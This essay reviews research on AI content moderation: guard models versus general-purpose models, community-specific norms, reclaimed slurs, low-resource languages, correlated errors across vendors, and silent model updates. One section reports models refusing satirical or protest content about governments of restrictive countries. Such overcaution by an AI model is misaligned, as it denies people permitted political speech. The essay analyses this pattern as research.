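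A guard model trained on its developer's categories does badly with anyone else's. On ModerationBench's random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it comes from, scored 0.44. Bluesky's policy improved the guard model's score, but not enough to undo the effect of the extra training.

Other models are meant to accept whatever policy a platform supplies. Their developers report promising test results, but outside tests have been less favorable. Shieldstral, a small model of this type from the French company Mistral, flagged 34% of the random Bluesky posts. It caught 96% of the violations, but only 7% of the posts it flagged broke a rule, which gave it an F1 of 0.13. A general-purpose Mistral model with eight times as many parameters scored 0.35.

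The test setup probably explains part of this. Majumdar and colleagues asked Shieldstral ten separate questions about each post, one for each label, and flagged the post if any answer passed the default threshold. Every harmless post therefore had ten chances to cause a false alarm. When Ovalle and colleagues held every model to the same 5% limit on chat conversations, Shieldstral caught 65.7% of harmful chatbot answers, more than any other model except Iris. A platform that adopts such a model therefore needs to set the threshold using its own posts.

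The same paper tested both sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, using Reflection's policy as the supplied text. Both scored more than 10 F1 points below Iris, and the best general-purpose models also outscored them. Reflection is a competitor and had trained Iris on that policy, so Iris had an advantage. The result fits OpenAI's admission that a classifier trained on many good labels can beat a model that reads the rule for the first time. Neither this comparison nor ModerationBench included CoPE, the model that Chakrabarti and colleagues trained on contradictory policies.

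Still, training can weaken a model's defaults. Song and colleagues took a small open model that scored 4.8 on their paired test and trained it on pairs of cases in which one policy permits an image and another forbids it. The trained model scored 72.1, well above Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers removed the comparison within each pair from the training, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, even though the training used the same kind of examples. The trained model's accuracy was 86.3% on policy definitions included in its training but 69.9% on new ones, so some of what it learned was specific to the training policies.

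A platform can apply the idea of matched cases without training a model. It can take a few dozen posts whose verdicts should depend on one clause, reverse the clause, and run the posts through the model again. For example, if its policy protects age groups, it can delete "age" from the list of protected groups and resubmit the comment about boomers and others like it. If the verdicts stay the same, the clause did not determine those verdicts.

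## Can one model judge by many communities' norms?

A model that enforces rules on Reddit has to apply different ones in each community. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of Reddit communities from 2011 to 2023, found some rules as formal as "Do not post users' personal information" and others as loose as "don't be a dick".

Pluralism here means that different communities can live by different rules. A history forum can remove jokes that a gaming forum rewards, and a gay men's group can let its members use a slur that a local news page forbids. A model serves pluralism only if it judges the same post differently in communities whose norms for it differ. This ability is separate from knowing that people disagree, since a model might accurately describe both sides of an argument about a slur and still remove the word everywhere.

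Models can recognise what kinds of rules communities have, though applying a community's norms to its posts is harder. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted Reddit rules into types such as harassment and spam, and agreed with the majority of three human coders on 67% of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.62, close to the coders' agreement with one another (0.65).

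### Reclaimed slurs

Members of some groups use reclaimed slurs among themselves to express pride or affection. The same word from an outsider is usually an attack. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how well AI systems tell the two uses apart. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word used against gay people, and the b-word used against women.

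The posts and labels came from Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. At least five members of the relevant community had read each post and, assuming its author belonged to the group, decided whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang treated the majority view as correct, which classified about 59% of the posts as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

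They tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a small Llama variant called WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard), with Perspective API as the baseline. On the scale described above, agreement with the community majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word, which people of all kinds now use casually. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04. There was no consistent difference between the moderation systems and the general-purpose models.

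WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with the help of extra definitions.

Some of this failure comes from the test. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models this. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard don't classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang treated any flag from these models as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. WildGuard's developers made it mainly to screen requests to chatbots. Several of the models are also old by 2026 standards, and the audit includes none of the newer ones that did best on ModerationBench.

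The human labels used to judge the models are also unreliable. Chance and colleagues recruited their 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and agreement within each group was low: 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, where 0 again means chance agreement. No model could reliably match a majority that might change with a different handful of annotators. Both the annotators and the models agreed least on the n-word, so the systems' poor results on language reclaimed within Black communities may partly reflect unstable labels, though that doesn't excuse a system that flags every reclaimed use.

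The disagreement also shows why an identity group is a poor substitute for a community with rules. Two forums for Black users could reasonably adopt opposite rules on the n-word, and pluralism would let each enforce its own. A majority vote among people who share an identity therefore doesn't determine the rule for either forum.

### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang then gave the models a second prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told them to assume the author belonged to the community. Results improved for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and worsened for Llama 3 and WildChat. Llama Guard and WildGuard couldn't take the new instructions.

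The models' explanations changed more consistently. With the basic prompt, they had described reclaimed uses of the b-word as "playful" or "affectionately" meant. With the definitions, they explained reclaimed uses of all three slurs in words from the new prompt, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". Even when they judged a use of the n-word derogatory, "reclamatory", also from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it.

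ShieldGemma's results show how a better score can mislead. When Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But calling every post reclaimed would have given an F1 of about 0.74. The average probability the model gave for a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The statement mostly made the model more lenient, so a community that added it would keep more of its own posts but also see more real abuse.

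### What a community rewards

Another way to test a model's grasp of local norms is to have it predict which comments a community likes. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/2007scape, a gaming forum. Half the comments were in the top 5% of their community by votes, half were in the bottom 70%, and models had to tell the two groups apart. This is only indirect evidence about moderation, because an unpopular comment may break no rule.

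The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a system ranks a random popular comment above a random unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.58 and GPT-5-mini 0.53. The best prompted result was 0.62, from GPT-4o when its prompt also included the comment being answered and a description of the community. ModernBERT, a far smaller model that the researchers trained separately on each community's comments, averaged 0.74.

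With basic prompts, the language models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities valued. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it tended to reject short, witty or sweary comments as low-effort or unprofessional. In gaming communities, it dismissed in-jokes as irrelevant. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong, which are unacceptable on a forum like r/AskHistorians.

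The 80% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by votes, but half the test comments were, so a model that took the question literally would say no too often. The prompted models also answered only yes or no, while ModernBERT gave a probability, which scores higher on a ranking measure. Training on local examples did help, though. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, which make a fairer comparison because they also answered only yes or no. These scored 0.64 and 0.65 from the comment alone, and 0.70 and 0.71 with the added context.

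Each community may not need its own model. A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 communities scored 0.73, only 0.01 below the average of the separate models, so much of what it learned must be common across Reddit. But the separate models did about as well with about a fifteenth of the data each. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and communities may now differ from one another more or less than they did then.

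### When people disagree

A model can also fail a community by treating an open question as settled. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers judge whether it was acceptable. They asked a model to judge each dilemma once for every human verdict, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people. The study is about moral advice, so it too is indirect evidence about moderation.

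The models' judgments were close to people's when people agreed with each other. On average, the share of the time that OpenAI's GPT models approved of an action differed from the share of readers who approved by about 25 percentage points. Where readers split nearly evenly, the difference was about 34 points, so if half the readers approved of an action, a model might approve 84% of the time. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2% of theirs.

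Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders did not help. Russo and colleagues had more success giving the model a different set of values for each answer, drawn from the reasons readers had given for similar dilemmas. The average gap fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for a panel of several models. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because the sets of values came from the same body of comments.

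A model could match the overall spread of opinion perfectly and still be unable to moderate by each community's norms. A platform has to leave a post up or take it down, and a model that reproduced an even split by deciding at random would treat identical posts differently. If two communities have opposite rules, the model has to apply each rule consistently within that community.

### Languages with little training text

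Communities also differ in language, and models learn far more from some languages than from others. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) cites a study in which the amount of digital material in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o matched a society's values, as measured by surveys. Error rates for languages with few resources were more than five times those for well-resourced ones. These figures concern values in general, and tests of hate speech detection give a more direct picture:

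- AfriHate collected hateful and abusive posts in fifteen African languages, with native speakers as annotators. Model performance depended heavily on the language, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts.
- In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), most models did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several open models struggled with Tamil and Tagalog.
- A model trained on English hate speech did notably badly on slurs in other languages but almost perfectly on harmless text, according to *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026). Its mistakes would mostly leave hateful posts up.

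The amount of text available in a language only partly explains how well models handle it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that three popular models did worse than people on a comprehension task in all 12 languages tested. The models did better in several Romance languages than in English, though some of those languages have fewer resources. People also mix languages within a post or write one language in another's script, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that most safety tests contain no such text.

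Meta's moderation previously covered about 80 languages. The company says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to regional slang and the code words of small subcultures. Because the 98% is a share of people, most of the world's languages could still be uncovered. Someone who posts in a small language but also speaks Swahili may count as covered. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) reports that the only African languages moderation systems handle with any consistency are Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. Meta broke down its early test results by policy area but not by language, so outsiders can't check how well the systems work in a newly covered language.

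### What the older systems missed

Earlier arrangements also served many of these communities badly. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of human moderators with the volume of posts in each language. Relative to post volume, X had 9% as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Arabic and Spanish, according to The Media Leader. YouTube gave most of the languages it covered proportionately more moderators than English, so the neglect on X was a choice.

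Arabic speakers have also suffered from too much moderation. At a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now described how, during a crisis, Meta lowered the confidence its systems needed to act on Arabic posts from 85% to 25%. Meta also had classifiers for Arabic hate speech when it had none for Hebrew. A platform could make the same choices with a newer model.

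Older classifiers also did badly on subcultures. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied toxic posts among fans of otome, romance games aimed mainly at women. On posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, Perspective had an F1 of 0.45 and OpenAI's moderation service had 0.18. General-purpose language models did far better, and the researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 for their Weibo analysis.

Large platforms already offered little local variety in moderation. AlgoSoc's *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes a study of more than 400 million moderation decisions in Europe, which found that platforms applied over 99% of them uniformly across the region. A shared model could reduce pluralism more on Reddit or Mastodon, where communities make their own moderation decisions.

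### Guidelines, examples and training

Communities could try to close the gap by writing their own guidelines, supplying examples or training a model. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) compares all three. The researchers worked with disability experts and advocacy organisations to write guidelines on harmful images of blind people and people with dwarfism. The guidelines cover, for instance, blind people shown wearing blindfolds in daily life and adults with dwarfism shown as fantasy characters. Experts then labelled 2,400 images, but these were AI-generated, so the study is indirect evidence about moderating users' posts.

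Existing safety detectors had passed every image, but the experts judged about 35% of them harmful. The table gives each method's best F1 across models.

| Method | Blindness and low vision | Dwarfism |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Guidelines alone | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Guidelines plus a few examples | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Guidelines turned into yes/no questions | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Small models fine-tuned on under 100 examples | 0.48 | 0.59 |
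| Copying the label of the most similar example | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The "guidelines alone" row overstates how well most models did, since most of them, including GPT-5, scored near zero. Breaking the guidelines into questions helped most with dwarfism, perhaps because a model that overlooks a general harm can still answer whether an adult looks like a child. A moderator could do the same with a rule about posts by first asking whether the author is talking about themselves. In the last row, a simple program that looked up the nearest labelled image beat the fine-tuned models on dwarfism and nearly matched them on blindness.

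Examples have had mixed results elsewhere. When Goyal and colleagues added three labelled comments from the same community to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.58 to 0.60 and the other two models did not improve. Three comments can't convey much of a community's taste, and the researchers didn't test prompts with more examples.

For text, the strongest evidence supports fine-tuning a model on a group's own judgments. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), Americans labeled 6,822 posts about eight groups, and half the labels on each post came from members of the group it was about. Most of the material was machine-written. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders more often called them toxic. A small Llama model agreed with members' judgments on 64.3% of test posts before fine-tuning and 75.2% after fine-tuning on members' labels. The best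 model without this fine-tuning reached 69.7%, and Perspective reached 58.6%.

But training the same model on outsiders' labels raised it to 72.3%, so most of the gain came from having human labels at all, and only about three points came from using the group's own labels. Three points is around 20 of the 669 test posts.

Fine-tuning can also lower performance, as it did in *SEAHateCheck* for Malay, Thai and Indonesian. It also makes rules harder to change, which loses the main advantage of policy-as-prompt. When Xu and colleagues deleted one type of harm from the guidelines, their fine-tuned models flagged it less often but did not stop, and their detection of the other harms shifted by around 20% on average. Adding a harm was about as disruptive. A community that revises its rules every few months might have to retrain its model each time.

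It is hard to predict how much labelled material a community needs. Increasing the training examples from 40 to 600 raised the score for detecting harmful images of dwarfism above 0.8, but a similar increase barely helped with images of blindness. Each of the separate ModernBERT models was trained on about 4,000 comments. An old, busy forum could find that many in its archive of votes and removals, but a new one, or one in a language with few written posts, would have to rely on its written rules and what the model has already learned.

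## Do platforms using similar models make the same mistakes?

A user whose posts one platform keeps misjudging can try another, but this helps only if the other platform's model makes different decisions. Wisniak fears that it often won't, because so many platforms will build on so few models. That fear combines the claim that few companies supply the models with the claim that the models classify posts alike, and either can be true without the other. Forums that rent the same model may get different decisions from it if their policies differ and the model follows them. Renting from different developers may still lead to the same decisions, since the developers trained their models on much the same text from the web.

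### Who supplies the models

A platform that doesn't train its own model can choose from a fair number of suppliers. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, lists two products from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Hive offer others. A platform can also write a policy for a rented general-purpose model such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, or download an open-weight one from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

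A list of suppliers doesn't show how many platforms each one serves. For hiring, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure showing that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used one vendor's algorithms in May 2023. Perspective's daily request count doesn't show what share of all moderation it handles. Even a count of each supplier's customers could understate how many platforms share a model, because some vendors fine-tune another company's model. Two platforms with different suppliers may both depend on Llama, for example.

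Perspective's history shows that a service can become the standard without being the best. Hartmann and colleagues attribute its popularity among researchers to its price, its speed, Google's name and the fact that other researchers already used it. Perspective was free and answered in about a tenth of a second, while Amazon charged for each image its own tool analysed. Forum owners looking for a replacement will probably care about price and convenience too, but they could still spread across many models instead of all moving to the cheapest one.

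Differences in judgment may also help keep the market open to competitors. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same request. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models win over users with risky requests. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, the proprietary models could gain an even larger share. The study covers chatbots, so it offers only indirect evidence about moderation, but a forum for drug users might likewise choose a weaker model because it tolerates its members' posts.

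### Five platforms and one joke

Suppose five platforms all permit jokes older people make about their own age, and each platform's model wrongly removes 10% of them. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all five remove the same joke is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five platforms use one model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 10.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this comparison into a measure:

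H = (share of people who fail everywhere) ÷ (product of the separate failure rates)

The denominator is the rate that independent decisions would produce. A ratio of 1 therefore means no more overlap than chance, and the shared model in the example scores 0.1 ÷ 0.00001, or 10,000. Dividing by this rate matters because several error-prone models will often fail the same person by chance alone.

Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose 80% of the jokes are so plainly harmless that no model removes them, while each model removes half of the other 20%, independently of the other models. Each platform still removes 10% of the jokes, but the chance that all five remove a given joke is now 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or 1 in 160. The table shows what happens to 100,000 jokes posted on all five platforms.

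| | Independent errors | Independent errors, but only on hard jokes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals in total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Jokes removed at least once | 40,951 | 19,375 | 10,000 |
| Jokes removed everywhere | 1 | 625 | 10,000 |
| H | 1 | 625 | 10,000 |

The total number of wrongful removals is the same whether platforms share a model or make independent errors. A shared model concentrates the removals on fewer jokes, whose writers then have nowhere else to post them. With independent errors, four in ten jokes are removed from at least one platform, but nearly all of them stay up on another.

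### Why concentrated errors might be worse

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary decisions wrong people when they fall on the same people everywhere. They imagine a manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces. In their view this wrongs nobody, because employers have no general duty to choose sensibly. But if a whole industry adopts one algorithm with an equally arbitrary preference, the same people lose their chance of a job at every company. The usual fairness tests can miss this, because an algorithm may make as many mistakes about men as about women while failing the same individuals every time.

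Losing a post usually matters much less than losing a career, but if platforms share a model that misclassifies someone's dialect or humour, that person could lose access to a large part of public conversation. Creel and Hellman propose making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness. This suits hiring better than moderation, because a platform that removed one of two identical jokes at random would have trouble explaining the decision to the joke's author.

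Sharing an algorithm can also hurt the organisations that share it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that when several employers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each employer alone. This can happen without the sudden breakdown that people have in mind when they compare shared software to a single-crop field. But the result depends on employers competing for the same candidates, and platforms don't compete for posts in that way, since the same post can appear on all of them.

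The best-argued defence of shared algorithms also comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing one changes only which ten. They concede that the argument fails if each employer hires everyone above a fixed score, because using different algorithms would then leave fewer people without a job.

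Removal works like the fixed score because a platform has no quota of posts to leave up, so the defence doesn't cover wrongful removals. It does apply to ranking, since a feed has limited places at the top and most posts will miss out whichever model is used.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that bias is easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm, which applies to removal as well. A charity that discovers that a shared model misreads jokes about age has to persuade one developer instead of five. This helps only if somebody looks for the bias and the developer is willing to fix it.

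### How much do models' errors overlap?

The best evidence from real decisions is about job applicants. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) studied records from pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. The data covered about 3.4 million people and 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each application had been rejected independently at that rate, only about 1 person in 6,000 would have been rejected all ten times. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the researchers' own analysis also found more repeated rejection than chance predicts.

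Pymetrics trained its models on examples of each client's own employees, though some models served more than one company. Customising a vendor's system therefore doesn't necessarily make its errors independent, and platforms that each write their own policy for the same model should expect some shared errors too. But part of the overlap in hiring came from reusing applicants' game results. Pymetrics kept and reused these for up to 330 days, so one poor result could count against an applicant ten times. Moderation lacks this source of overlap because each new post gives the model new content to judge.

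How a platform adapts a shared model may also matter. In experiments for the 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made models fail more of the same people. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Errors overlapped more when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer, and less when they fine-tuned the whole model. If today's much larger models behave similarly, platforms that fine-tune will share fewer errors than platforms that only write a prompt, but this needs to be tested.

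Models from different companies make many of the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time on a question with four options and 11% on one with ten. The errors of the more accurate models overlapped most, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies.

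In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using both would therefore give a platform almost no variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

These figures don't apply directly to removal decisions. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that both misjudge a post always agree. The relevant measure for moderation is how often they misjudge the same posts.

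The result also depends on what counts as independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two of the same datasets. When they accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. Difficulty also varies in the middle column of the table, where H is 625 although no model influences any other.

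That doesn't settle the matter in the models' favour, because the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model shares a weakness, the questions it affects will look hard, even though they may be hard only for models. When Jo and colleagues examined only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models for comparison. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement.

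The problem would be serious in moderation. If every model removes posts containing reclaimed slurs, this method would classify those posts as difficult, although the people who use the slurs may find them easy to understand. A study of moderation could instead estimate difficulty from how much people in the relevant community disagree about each post, and then check whether the models still make mistakes on the same posts.

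A user whose post was removed can try another platform. If the post is merely hard to judge, that platform's model has a separate chance of allowing it, 50% in the example, but moving won't help if the models share a blind spot.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt for each task, looking for both sameness and arbitrary variation. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all failed the same person, leaving that person no alternative. Even a single model's predictions changed somewhat with the wording of the prompt.

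Platforms that write their own prompts for the same model should therefore reach different verdicts on some posts. Some of these differences may be due to chance rather than to what the platforms want, since Palla and colleagues found that changing punctuation alone could reverse a verdict.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

Direct comparisons of hate speech decisions show much more disagreement than people worried about sameness would expect. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most of the sentences said that "all" or "some" members of a group had a hateful quality, and many included a call to exclude or hurt them. The researchers used the same phrases for 125 groups, from religions to "woke people", and added a smaller number of positive and neutral sentences.

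On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94 and Perspective gave them 0.51. Hateful sentences about woke people scored 0.94 with Mistral's service and 0.42 with OpenAI's. The systems were most consistent about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least consistent about education, class and interest groups such as animal rights activists. Age was closer to the least consistent groups, so a platform's choice of vendor could easily decide what happens to the comment about boomers.

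The systems disagreed most about positive sentences. Mistral's service gave sentences praising members of the alt-right an average score of 0.96, while GPT-4o gave them 0.00. Mistral's scores seem to have depended on the group's name, and GPT-4o's on what the sentence said about the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored positive sentences containing slurs for Black people between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them below 0.15. A forum whose members reclaim such slurs would have been moderated very differently depending on which of these two it used, although neither company had written a rule for that forum.

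Some of this disagreement is only a difference in scale. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. If both services score a sentence at 0.5, only OpenAI's flags it, while at 0.7 both do. Two services can therefore give a sentence the same score but make different decisions, or give it different scores but make the same decision.

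The systems also differed in what they measured, since Perspective scores toxicity rather than hate speech. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which compares GPT-4, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service on comments from German newspapers, notes that differing definitions of hateful or harmful speech limit comparisons between such tools.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see what the models would do by themselves. Their test resembles what happens when a forum owner types only the word "hateful" into a prompt. A platform with a detailed policy should see less disagreement, as with the Bluesky posts, where the leading models agreed in clear cases. The seven systems date from 2024 or earlier, and the test's template sentences contain none of the irony and coded language that make real posts difficult. The test shows that vendors' defaults differed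 widely, but it does not measure how often real platforms reach different decisions.

### Leanings that vendors share

Models can disagree about particular posts and still have similar biases. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pick the best 10 of 100 real posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit. They tested six prompts and repeated the task 100 times for each combination of model, platform and prompt. In total, the models picked 54,000 posts from the 540,000 they were shown.

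All three models favoured polarising posts under almost every prompt. This tendency was second strongest when the prompt said only "Rank these posts", so leaving out ranking criteria did not make the models neutral. On X, where profiles gave clues to authors' politics, left-leaning authors gained about 9 percentage points over their share of the posts on offer, and right-leaning authors lost about 4. The models received only the text of each post, not the author's name or profile.

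The models differed more over toxic posts. When asked for posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments, Claude and Gemini strongly favoured toxic ones, and GPT-4o Mini favoured them only slightly. All three avoided toxic posts when asked for informative ones. Clear instructions changed the models' treatment of toxicity much more reliably than their political lean, although asking for popular posts nearly removed the advantage of left-leaning authors.

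The political effect was statistically small, and its cause is uncertain. Pagan and colleagues used two other language models to guess authors' politics and got no answer for over a third of the authors. The three models also preferred posts about news and social issues to posts about daily life, and left-leaning authors may have written more of the former. A model with this lean might still apply a removal rule evenly, because removing posts is a different task from picking them for a feed. But a shared lean in ranking could affect which opinions people see even if no platform removes anything. X already ranks its feeds with Grok, and Bluesky has launched Attie, a tool that uses Claude to build feeds from a user's description.

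The Oversight Board found that models also share a tendency in what they will write. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it tested ten models from six developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026 it sent each model seven types of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent every request five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 answers. It sorted them into refusals and compliance using a version of CoPE, which matched human reviewers' decisions on 97% of a test sample.

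When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused, on average, 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
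| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Models from four competing developers were much more reluctant to comply when the target was a government that punishes its critics. But Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so a platform can't predict how a model will behave just from knowing who supplies it. Local law can't fully explain the pattern, because Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The Oversight Board could not determine whether the pattern came from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. For the other types of request, which asked for opinions or for content about violence, refusal rates hardly differed between the two groups of places.

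This is only indirect evidence about moderation. A model that won't write a limerick about the King of Thailand might still leave one up, because judging a text is a different task from producing it. Researchers could test this by giving the same models a platform's policy and already written flyers about different leaders, then comparing how many they flag. If the pattern held, platforms in countries with strong protection for speech could end up removing criticism that only Thai law forbids.

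### Shared errors or the luck of the vendor

Critics of delegation can object whether or not the models agree. If the models agree, their errors reach every platform, and if they disagree, the decision on a post depends on which vendor the platform happened to choose. Because this objection applies to either result, it isn't very informative, so it helps to ask why platforms' decisions differ.

Users get a real choice when two platforms' models reach different verdicts because the platforms have different rules. If the rules are the same and only the model vendors differ, a difference in verdicts is arbitrary, but the author of a post can at least try the other platform. The worst case for users is when platforms with different rules reach the same verdict, because switching platforms then makes no difference. This case is also the hardest to notice, since each platform can point to its own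 policy.

Using different models gives wrongly treated users somewhere else to go, but it can also leave more harmful posts online. Suppose the 100,000 posts in the table were threats or people's home addresses, and each platform's model missed 10% of them. With independent errors, about 41% of the posts would stay up on at least one platform, compared with 10% under a shared model, and one surviving copy may be enough to do the damage. But someone who finds a wording that gets past a shared model can use it on every platform, so the 10% might soon rise.

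A platform can also look for variety within its own system by consulting several models. Wisniak recommends this, as do Fasching and Lelkes. But a simple majority vote may be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this from legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often confirmed the mistake.

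Running several models helps more if the platform has a person review the posts they disagree on, much as Huang suggests for disagreements between a person and a model. This review would catch many of the posts whose outcome depends on the choice of vendor. It can't catch errors that all the models share, so the platform still needs people to check a sample of the unanimous decisions.

Hedden and Raghavan say that a well-built combination of algorithms can, in theory, do at least as well as leaving each organisation to use its own, but they doubt whether anyone can build one in practice. If someone did and sold it to all five platforms, the platforms would again make the same mistakes, though perhaps fewer of them.

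## Do the rules change when the model is updated?

Even if a platform compares several models and chooses the one that best suits its policy, a later update to that model can change which posts are removed while the written rules stay the same. This is called policy drift. The comment about boomers, for example, might stay up in March and come down in June.

### How a model changes under a platform

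Developers sometimes retrain a model without changing its name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw offered no fixed versions or change log, announced updates only to a group, and warned that it would not announce every update even there.

A developer can also change the rules without changing the model. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service with the same parameters but a new safety filter (Facchini 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*).

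Many platforms request a model by a general name, such as one ending in "latest", and the model's developer decides which version answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Requests that use a more specific-looking name can also be sent to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google noted the switch in its changelog, but the model's answers don't show it.

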